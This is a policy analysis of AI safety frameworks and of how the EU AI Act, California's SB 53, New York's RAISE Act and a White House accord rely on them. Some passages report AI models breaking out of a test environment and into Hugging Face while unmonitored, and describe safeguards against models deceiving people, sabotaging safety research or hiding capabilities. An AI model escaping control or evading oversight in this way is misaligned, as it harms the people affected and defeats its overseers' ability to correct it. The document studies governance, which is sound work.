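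Scannell's argument follows the wording more closely, though the Commission's fits the purpose better, because an exemption for testing makes sense only if the test stays inside the laboratory. But the Commission's argument makes the law depend on the outcome. If two companies ran the same careless test, only the one whose model got out would come under the Act, and an inspector could not step in until a model had escaped.

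The Code covers some aspects of model development more clearly than the Act does. In recital (a), signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate risks during development, before a model reaches the market. An appendix also requires "sandboxes", isolated environments that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted commitments about development that the Act may not impose on a non-signatory like Meta. But the Code is only a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover testing, a signatory could violate these commitments during a test without breaking the law.

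Critics thought the AI Office was too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Euronews's October report described requests for information but no finding that either company had broken the Act. The Commission's questions to both companies were still in the news on 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the AI Office had updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work.

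### How much the AI Office has taken over

So far the AI Office has asserted itself most on scope and procedure. The Commission has claimed authority over escaped models, though some lawyers disagree, and has published a checklist for allocating responsibility. On how much risk is acceptable, the public evidence points more towards the Office accepting what signatories already do. Companies still choose their own risk tiers, and the Office's known position on marginal-risk clauses is to restrict them but still allow them.

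It makes sense to begin with procedure, because a team of about 40 can check whether a company gave evaluators access far more easily than it can decide whether a 50% score on virology questions is the right threshold. If the team rejected a threshold, it would also need a better one, and much of the expertise for setting one is inside the companies. But a well-run procedure could become the accepted proof of safety while nobody examines the threshold.

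Unlike the companies, the AI Office can compare every signatory's risk tiers and safety margins and identify the most permissive. Signatories must send it their complete safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, along with detailed reports on their models, while competitors and the public see at most a summary. If the Office published the range, or announced that margins below a certain size were inadequate, it would be setting the standard itself. If it only compared them privately and questioned the outliers, the typical company's choice would become the requirement, and outsiders could not judge whether that choice was safe.

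## AI companies' safety frameworks: how a common form arose

The risk tiers and safety margins that the AI Office can compare come from the companies' own safety frameworks. AI companies began publishing these frameworks almost two years before the AI Act's duties applied to them, unlike American employers, who invented complaint procedures in response to a vague statute. The Code's first commitment then required every signatory to have a framework.

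### One threshold, from the test to the decision

A framework consists largely of if-then rules: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company should have certain safeguards in place. A current example is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds is for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner.

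Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed. The speed must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. If a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

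No single test can measure this acceleration. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put it at less than twofold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

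On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. Relying on forecasts is cautious, because measurements show that research has sped up only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating some of them.

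Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work but not to an automatic halt. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test how its models tend to behave. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same. Some stricter measures, such as controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model, appear only as recommendations for the whole industry.

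At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision depends heavily on a marginal-risk argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve it.

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The threshold didn't automatically require the pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time. A framework can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will do, in this case because Anthropic did more than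 its framework automatically required.

### A short history

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The idea came partly from METR. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes first-hand the work with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea. One aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since a company that had promised not to train a dangerous model without safeguards would need to have them ready in time.

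OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, though the promise was not legally binding. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

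Competition for staff also helped to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. This is a founder's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It works best for practices that recruits can easily see from outside the company, such as publishing a safety framework.

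Other organisations then described the common form. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, wrote in 2024 that frameworks typically contain thresholds, safeguards, ways to identify and assess risks, commitments to pause, and rules about who decides. METR published a survey of the frameworks' common elements in 2025. Neither organisation scored the companies, but a description of what most companies do can still work as a standard, because a company writing its first framework will probably include whatever the others have.

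### A template that interprets the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template that companies can download, edit and fill in. METR based it mainly on the Code and secondarily on its own survey of common elements. Existing company practice can thus pass through the survey and the template into the framework that a new company sends to the regulator.

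The template also settles some unclear points in the Code. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to contain a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, which might mean one page or fifty. METR writes, "We interpret this requirement to include" an account of how the company will meet commitments 2 to 6. Its reasons are that the Code's glossary defines risk assessment by reference to commitments 2 to 4 and that the Code's mitigations are in commitments 5 and 6. On this reading, a framework must cover how the company identifies and analyses risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and protects its models against misuse and theft.

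That is a sensible interpretation, but METR has no authority to make it binding. Suppose five small developers use the template and a sixth writes three general pages of its own. After reading five detailed frameworks, an official at the AI Office will probably think the sixth is incomplete. The Code defines "state of the art" partly by what providers accept as best practice, so the official could cite the other five as evidence. METR's interpretation would then have become the accepted meaning of Measure 1.1 without a ruling from the AI Office.

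In the November 2025 version of its template, METR marks which passages come from the Code, which from California law, and which from neither. If a developer fills in the template and deletes the key, readers can no longer tell these passages apart and may mistake METR's suggestions for legal requirements.

The template's risk tiers show how one company's judgement can become the standard for another. METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers. For biological weapons, METR needed a measurable sign that a model could significantly help a non-expert cause more than 100 deaths. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached a similar threshold. The template therefore treats any model with similar scores on biology tests as having reached the tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This method would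 have passed on the three companies' judgements even if they had been complacent rather than cautious.

Two documents can also use the same number for different thresholds. The template's example tier for AI research includes a model that more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress itself to double, and its policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' speed. If researchers write experiments twice as fast but still have to wait for the same computers to run them, the pace of progress will less than double. Anthropic's threshold is therefore probably harder to reach.

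METR says it doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. One of its examples of a limit on overall risk, taken from another paper, is a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only illustrative, but the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft also began with a rough estimate.

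### What the frameworks actually promise

Earlier in 2025, Stelling and other researchers searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages matching the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters were mostly working with ideas the industry already knew, although a company can mention a subject without promising to do much about it.

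The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is a better test of what companies promise. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched whichever existing framework was best on each criterion. A regulator could use this figure to answer a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

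The combined score was 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve by copying others' oversight arrangements. It was only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Code leaves companies to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a regulator that looks to industry practice for an answer will find little guidance.

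These scores are based on documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The researchers mostly checked whether a commitment was present, which is easier than judging whether it was any good. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and a different group might weight the criteria differently. Still, only an extraordinary change of weights would make a median of 18% reassuring. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework by two months.

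### Anthropic's rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

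Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everybody else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if, for example, Anthropic has three close competitors and only two of them have strong safety measures, though the company says it would strongly consider waiting anyway.

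A third commitment works in the other direction. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. The commitment to try is consistent with Learned Hand's view that a company can be negligent for not adopting an available safeguard, even if most of its industry hasn't adopted it either.

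The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and obtain an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. The table lists the main changes since 2024, which Anthropic records in the policy's changelog.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; no fixed safety buffer between tests and thresholds | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice |
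| May 2025 | Security standard for dangerous models no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold models back | Regular public risk reports; published safety goals |
| April 2026 | | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

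The July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only restored progress to its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed to half, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. The clarification is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect a week before the date on which METR thought the company might already have crossed it. Four months later, Anthropic still declared the threshold met.

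### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI made its main revision in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to whichever competitor has the weakest safeguards, so it requires very little if that competitor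 has almost none.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. As part of that focus, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, pointing out that OpenAI's original "critical" level for persuasion described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their interests.

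The Code, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match the Code and California law. Its contents list includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the other three compulsory risks. OpenAI had removed harmful manipulation from its own framework, and the Code, which it didn't write, made it address that risk again. This is good evidence that companies and regulators influence each other.

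OpenAI's practice has since moved beyond its main framework. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, it admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A framework that matches safeguards to capability depends on the company assessing that capability correctly, much as Boeing's safety assessment depended on how severe it judged an MCAS failure to be.

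OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during such training or testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to include these safeguards. Two weeks later, it was still applying the April 2025 version when it decided that its new model, Astra, met the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

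### Learning from experience, or lowering the bar

A charitable explanation for these revisions is that companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to carry them out. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the delay had made the tests better (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that nobody could confidently calculate the safety buffer its policy required. Keeping a requirement that nobody can meet doesn't make a model safer, and it may teach staff to treat the other requirements as optional. GovAI similarly argues, in discussing the 2026 rewrite, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

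The less charitable reading is that companies relax a commitment when it is about to become difficult to keep. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, eight days before it released the first model it applied that standard to. It explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but because the change came so close to the release, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic made it for that reason or because the original commitment was inconvenient.

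The two readings fit different changes. Replacing a safety buffer that nobody could calculate looks like learning. The February 2026 rewrite is harder to describe that way, because Anthropic had concluded that its competitors might not hold back, not that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. Concern about competitors can be a sound reason for a company to change its plans, but it gives a regulator no reason to think that the new level of risk is acceptable.

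Anthropic's rewrite of its framework matters more now that the Code and state laws refer to these documents. GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the whole industry. If the company with the highest-scoring framework withdraws a promise, regulators have a weaker best practice to cite, even if no other company changes its framework.

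Anthropic and OpenAI have started to separate their voluntary frameworks from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy, and OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" for its legal framework. This lets a company keep ambitious goals in its voluntary framework without making them legal commitments. It also gives the company a reason to put as little as possible in the document that a regulator can enforce.

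## California, New York and Washington: binding companies to texts they write

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI company that departs from its own safety framework can be breaking California law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the biggest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. There is no federal equivalent, but in September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls and outside audits.

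### What SB 53 asks for

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and its review of all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

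The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that nobody is meaningfully supervising, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

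The act sets no minimum standards for the ten subjects. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it gives a novice modest help with a pathogen, and another only once it can design a new pathogen unaided. Both would satisfy the item on thresholds, which only requires a company to describe one. In the act's findings, legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but they didn't make due care a duty.

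Industry practice falls under the first of the ten subjects, how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement is weak, since a company could probably satisfy it by writing that it reviews such practices every year and adopts those it finds useful. But if the company writes that it will follow a particular industry guideline, the state can hold it to that guideline, even though no legislator or regulator has approved it.

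A company must review its framework at least once a year and may rewrite it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change, but no official has to accept that justification.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework, failing to follow it, and making a materially misleading statement about following it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Unlike SB 53, earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits and, for some AI, a "kill switch", according to the law firm Steptoe.

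### New York trades a vague duty for California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version imposed an open-ended duty about results by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and left companies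 to supply the specifics that Hochul had found lacking.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
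| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

New York's penalties had been $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

New York's new office may matter more than the fines. It will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and the law firm Davis Polk expects it to administer the act and enforce some of its provisions. It can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). California's SB 53 gives no state agency a general power to decide what an adequate framework contains. If New York's office required every threshold to be measurable, companies could no longer rely on words like "severe". Companies will probably contest whether its power extends that far.

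### When the breach is a broken promise

In the employment cases, a judge could find a complaint procedure sound and still rule that the employer had discriminated. But SB 53 imposes no safety duty separate from the framework. A developer that follows a poor framework has complied, provided that the framework covers the ten subjects and the developer is honest about it.

California's legislature accepted the companies' definitions in advance, whereas the courts Edelman studied came to accept such definitions gradually. An American nuclear plant that used its industry's guide was at least using a text that the regulator had read, criticised and endorsed.

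The Californian approach corrects one failure of the employment cases, in which employers could benefit from procedures they didn't follow. Under SB 53, the whole case is whether the company followed its own rules, which the court also checked in *McDowell*. An attorney general's office can decide this by comparing what the company wrote with what it did, without judging whether a threshold is the right one. This works well as long as everybody agrees on what the company wrote.

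### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its approach precautionary and listed safeguards such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

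The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, set out both sides. The framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. (Monitoring users for hacking, which OpenAI did announce, protects against a different danger.)

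OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model, which said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The dispute is about whether the framework already contained the autonomy condition.

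The Midas Project read the documents as requiring the safeguards once the model reached the high level in cybersecurity. OpenAI read them as requiring the safeguards only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, and it had concluded that the model wasn't. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release.

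Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it is unclear whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule the capability out, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

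OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold but assumed that it had, yet it concluded that the model fell short on autonomy despite having no definitive test. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as clearly low results on the autonomy tests and borderline results on the cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI itself decided which uncertainty called for caution, and its conclusion about autonomy determined whether its own framework required more safeguards.

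Admitting ambiguity also gives OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about the framework if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no matching exception for failing to follow the framework. A sincere misreading could therefore protect OpenAI against a charge of making a misleading statement and still leave it exposed to a charge of not following its framework.

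In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule. If courts accept a company's own reading of its framework, companies will have a reason to leave important conditions vague and explain them when a model is ready. If courts read ambiguities against the company, companies will have a reason to write less. The second problem seems more tolerable, because anyone can see that a framework is short, but nobody can tell in advance what a vague one will turn out to mean.

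Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have ruled out this particular argument by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

Little is public about the state's response. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Other developers therefore have to draft their own frameworks without guidance on which reading California accepts.

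Private parties can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can cite the act in other lawsuits. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, plaintiffs brought a class action under California's computer fraud law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they cite SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

### What counts towards 10²⁶

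A company can also influence whether SB 53 covers a model at all, even though the threshold is an exact number. The total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. For ordinary language models, engineers estimate the operations in the original run as about six for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

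- Original run: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations
- Reinforcement learning, say: 2 × 10²⁵ operations
- Total: 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The original run alone would leave the model just outside the law, and the reinforcement learning brings it in.

Developers often use one model to write training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. SB 53's definition mentions neither practice, so it is harder to tell whether the computing involved counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computing used to generate synthetic data. The EU also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. New York's June 2025 bill specifically covered some distilled models, but judging by IRMI's account of the definition, the final act counts computing power in much the same way as California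 does.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it in-house. It then uses that model to train a smaller one, which takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations and is nearly as capable, and sells the smaller model to the public. The large model makes the company a frontier developer, and its framework must cover risks from using that model internally, but the smaller model arguably isn't a frontier model.

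In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably work out which models the law covers. They have to depend on figures from the company, which may not have counted operations the way SB 53 prescribes.

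Anthropic probably remains covered. The definition applies to a company that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, and the word "most" suggests that some Claude models exceeded the threshold. But SB 53 requires a framework only for a developer's frontier models, so it may not cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. If Anthropic's published framework promises to cover the smaller models too, the attorney general could argue that breaking that promise is still a failure to comply with the framework, and the law's reach would then depend on what the company chose to promise.

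The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated. It warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it didn't mention models at the frontier that fall below the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature must pass a new statute to change them.

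### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Meta had previously refused the EU's Code. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees everyone involved.

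The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

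The companies will evidently write these standards themselves. In the Accord they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the White House's December statement did not assign any government body to draft or approve the text. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. If the Forum also coordinates the standards, its role would resemble that of the Nuclear Energy Institute after Fukushima, but without a regulator publishing exceptions to its drafts.

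The government's analysis may also arrive too late to influence the text. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The 120 days end around 12 February, nearly two weeks after the companies' standards are due. Six companies would then have to redo finished work to follow any recommendation that differed from those standards. The nuclear industry's early purchases of pumps drew the same objection.

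Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks and still issue a favourable report. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the criticism is still valid.

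The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because a company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The two may therefore agree on the scope of the work before there is anything definite to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The Accord, which has only moral force in Washington, could still gain legal force indirectly. If all six companies adopt similar internal standards, those standards will closely resemble the "industry-consensus best practices" that a Californian framework has to address. A developer that then writes them into its framework would face penalties for ignoring them. The Accord's terms would have become enforceable in California without a vote in either government.

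A more permanent arrangement may follow. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the authority on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, it can expel them, and a federal agency must approve most changes to its rules. Without a statute, an AI version would lack all three features, and a company that disliked a rule could leave.

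### The price of a specific promise

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a critical first step on transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act makes companies easier to watch. A developer must publish its framework and, if it drops a commitment, its reason for doing so. The act also protects whistleblowers. The Midas Project had no power to demand documents, but it was able to build a serious complaint by comparing two that OpenAI had published.

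There is also a good argument for letting companies fill in the details, since they can update them faster than a legislature can. SB 53 set one precise technical threshold, and within about a year of the law taking effect, a leading developer reported building frontier models below it. Precise rules about tests or safeguards might have become outdated just as fast. A company can revise its framework in a week, but New York took more than three months to amend the RAISE Act even after the governor and legislators had agreed to.

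The main argument against such laws is that they make specific promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of outside testing before every major release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Under commercial pressure, the first stops after six weeks and the second does no outside testing. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first developer's model is much better tested, so the first developer has a reason to switch to vaguer wording the next year.

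The fine is at most $1 million per violation, so it alone is unlikely to drive that decision at a company with billions in revenue. Such a company would worry more about a public finding that it broke its safety promises, especially if it is trying to recruit researchers or sell shares. The incentive to promise little is therefore real but hard to measure, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before SB 53 took effect.

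Other rules partly offset the incentive. A developer that has signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements. Showing California a much weaker one would be awkward but not forbidden, and companies have already begun to write separate documents for regulators. New York's new office could do more by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. The second developer's promise would then be inadequate even if the developer kept it faithfully. Congress could override both states' laws, as some members have already tried to do with state rules on AI.
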